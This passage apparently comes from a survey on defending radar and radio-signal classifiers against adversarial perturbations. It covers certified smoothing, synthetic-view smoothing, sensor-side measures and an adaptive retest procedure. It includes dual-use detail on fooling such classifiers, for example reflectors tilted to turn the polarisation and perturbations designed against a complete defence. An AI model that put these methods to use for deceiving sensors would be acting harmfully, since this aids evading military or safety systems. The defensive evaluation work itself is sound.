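Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative function. It is 1.28 for p = 0.9 and 3.2 for p = 0.9993. At the chosen confidence, no perturbation with an l2 norm below R can change the label, however the attacker designed it, though the certified label can still be wrong.

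For a radio signal x, the radius corresponds to a power ratio:

certified PSR = R²/‖x‖²

With 10,000 copies and 99.9% confidence, p cannot exceed about 0.9993 even if every copy agrees. For 128 IQ samples, which contain 256 numbers, the largest certified perturbation therefore has 3.2²/256, or 4%, of the power of the noise the defender adds, which puts it 14 dB below that noise. If the added noise is 10 dB below the signal, the certificate covers a PSR of at most −24 dB. To cover a perturbation as strong as the signal, the defender would have to add noise 14 dB above the signal.

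*Filtered Randomized Smoothing* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) adds a low-pass filter to randomized smoothing because FGSM and PGD perturbations extend beyond the frequencies of most radio signals. On RML2016.10a, filtering and noise together raised accuracy by an average of 19.4% under FGSM and 18.2% under PGD. The filter suited single-sideband AM poorly because it removed about 90% of the signal's power. Perturbations that stay within the signal's band, like those of Wen and colleagues, would also pass through the filter.

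These gains are separate from the guarantee. The researchers chose σ = 0.001, so with 10,000 copies the radius R cannot exceed 0.0032. Even the weakest attack they discuss has a norm of 0.005, which is outside that radius.

Bright reflectors fall further outside the range that can be certified. A reflector that brightens nine pixels by half the brightness range changes the image by an l2 norm of 1.5. Certifying against it would require adding noise with a standard deviation of at least 0.47 to every pixel, which would hide the vehicle.

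*Semantic Smoothing via Novel View Synthesis for Robust SAR Image Classification* (Brignac, Tian and colleagues, 2026) replaces the noise with synthetic views. A generator takes one SAR image and its viewing angle and produces images of the vehicle from other angles. The classifier labels each view, and the majority label becomes the prediction. The table gives accuracy on a set of 500 MSTAR images, with either noise of σ = 0.002 or ten synthetic views.

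| Attack | No defence | Noise | Synthetic views |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 99.5% | 94.7% |
| PGD, limit 0.002 | 7.1% | 11.5% | 94.2% |
| SMGAA, one scatterer | 53.9% | 60.3% | 91.6% |
| OTSA, three scatterers | 30.5% | 27.6% | 85.6% |

The comparison probably understates how well noise can work as a defense. Accuracy on clean images fell to 20% at σ = 0.02, which suggests that the classifier had not been trained with noise, although smoothing normally requires it. The synthetic views provide no certified guarantee of robustness, and an attacker who knew the generator could try to corrupt every view at once. Brignac and colleagues leave testing this attack to future work.

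### Making the sensor harder to fool

Unlike synthetic views, a second radar pass from another direction adds new measurements, and the attacker's objects have to work from that direction too. The table lists what is known about this and other measures at the sensor.

| Measure | Added burden for the attacker | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Several viewing angles | The same objects must work from each direction | Simulated |
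| Several radio receivers | A separate transmitter must know the path to each one | Simulated |
| Other frequencies or polarisations | The objects must reflect suitably in each | Argued, not measured |
| Changed waveforms | Jammers and switched panels must adapt | Argued, not measured |
| Other kinds of sensor | The disguise must also work on a camera, for example | Argued, not measured |
| Human review | The change must also escape a person's notice | Image aids tested, but not with reviewers |

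In a simulation by Lemeire and colleagues, a single reflector worked about half as often when the attacker did not know the exact viewing angle.

Combining views by majority vote can make an attack more effective. Four reflectors designed for all directions fooled the classifier on 69.1% of images. If errors in three views were independent and always gave the same wrong label, a majority vote would be wrong 77% of the time. A system that required all three views to agree would be wrong 33% of the time and reject the signal 64% of the time. With 98% accuracy per view and no attack, the system requiring agreement would be correct about 94% of the time. Real errors are unlikely to be independent, especially between neighbouring angles.

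Using several receivers helps only when the perturbation comes from a separate transmitter, because a sender that alters its own signal delivers the perturbation to every receiver. In simulations, one perturbation also fooled two receivers when the attacker knew the signal path to each.

Recording a second polarisation could expose simple reflectors. An ideal corner reflector returns a horizontally polarised pulse without changing its polarisation, so it almost disappears from an image that records only vertically polarised echoes, while parts of a vehicle would remain visible. An attacker could respond with two-plate reflectors tilted at 45°, which turn the polarisation by 90°.

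Changing the waveform does little against metal reflectors but could disrupt a switched panel. For the radar Lemeire and colleagues simulate, a frequency shift of 2.4 MHz moves a false return by 3 m. If the chirp rises 10% faster, the same shift moves it by only 2.7 m, so it misses its intended position by almost one resolution cell.

To help human reviewers, Ye and colleagues highlight the pixels that most affect the classifier's answer. The highlighted areas included 69% to 94% of the added scatterers. The next step would be to measure how often analysts then fix a wrong label and how often they reject a correct one.

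### Which defences have faced an adaptive attack

| Defence | Attack on the whole defence? | Result or remaining gap |
|---|---|---|
| JiT-based denoising | None described | Needs gradients through the denoiser |
| Vector-quantised direct classifier | White-box | Needs averaging over random choices |
| Ye and colleagues' uncertainty detector | OTSA targets the label only | Needs an attack that also lowers uncertainty |
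| Brignac and colleagues' synthetic views | No | Needs an attack on the generator |
| Neural rejection | Yes, with universal perturbations | Needs an iterative attack |
| Hybrid system | Yes, with PGD | Needs other attacks and starting points |
| Yuan and Sahay's frequency-plot classifier | Yes | Accuracy fell sharply |

Filtered smoothing needs the same testing as the other defenses only for attacks beyond its certified radius, because its guarantee covers every attack within that radius.

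### A retest procedure

Before the test starts, the tester and the system's owner should agree on the largest share of wrong labels under attack and the largest share of refusals on clean signals that would still count as a pass.

1. Fix the defence, including its thresholds, and measure correct labels, wrong labels and refusals on clean recordings that played no part in its design.
2. Attack the bare classifier and pass the results through the defence, as a sanity check.
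3. Design new perturbations against the complete system. Use smooth approximations where gradients are missing, average over random choices, and require the perturbation to evade any detector as well as change the label.
4. Add more steps and starting points until success stops rising. Then raise the perturbation limit. If success does not approach 100%, repair the attack before continuing.
5. Try perturbations from surrogate models with similar defences, and a search that uses no gradients. If either beats the white-box attack, return to step 3.
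6. Repeat with changes the opponent could physically make, such as reflectors or transmitted signals, and with equally strong random controls.
7. Count an input as a failure if any permitted attack gives it a wrong label that the system accepts. If the opponent benefits from refusals, count those too.

The system passes if the upper 95% confidence limit for failures is below the agreed share and refusals of clean inputs stay within their limit. If the agreed share is 10% and the test uses 500 independent inputs, 35 failures (7%) give an upper limit of about 9%, which is low enough to pass, while 45 failures (9%) give about 11%, which is too high. Pieces cut from one recording do not count as independent inputs, and any later change to the classifier, the defence or its thresholds requires a new test.
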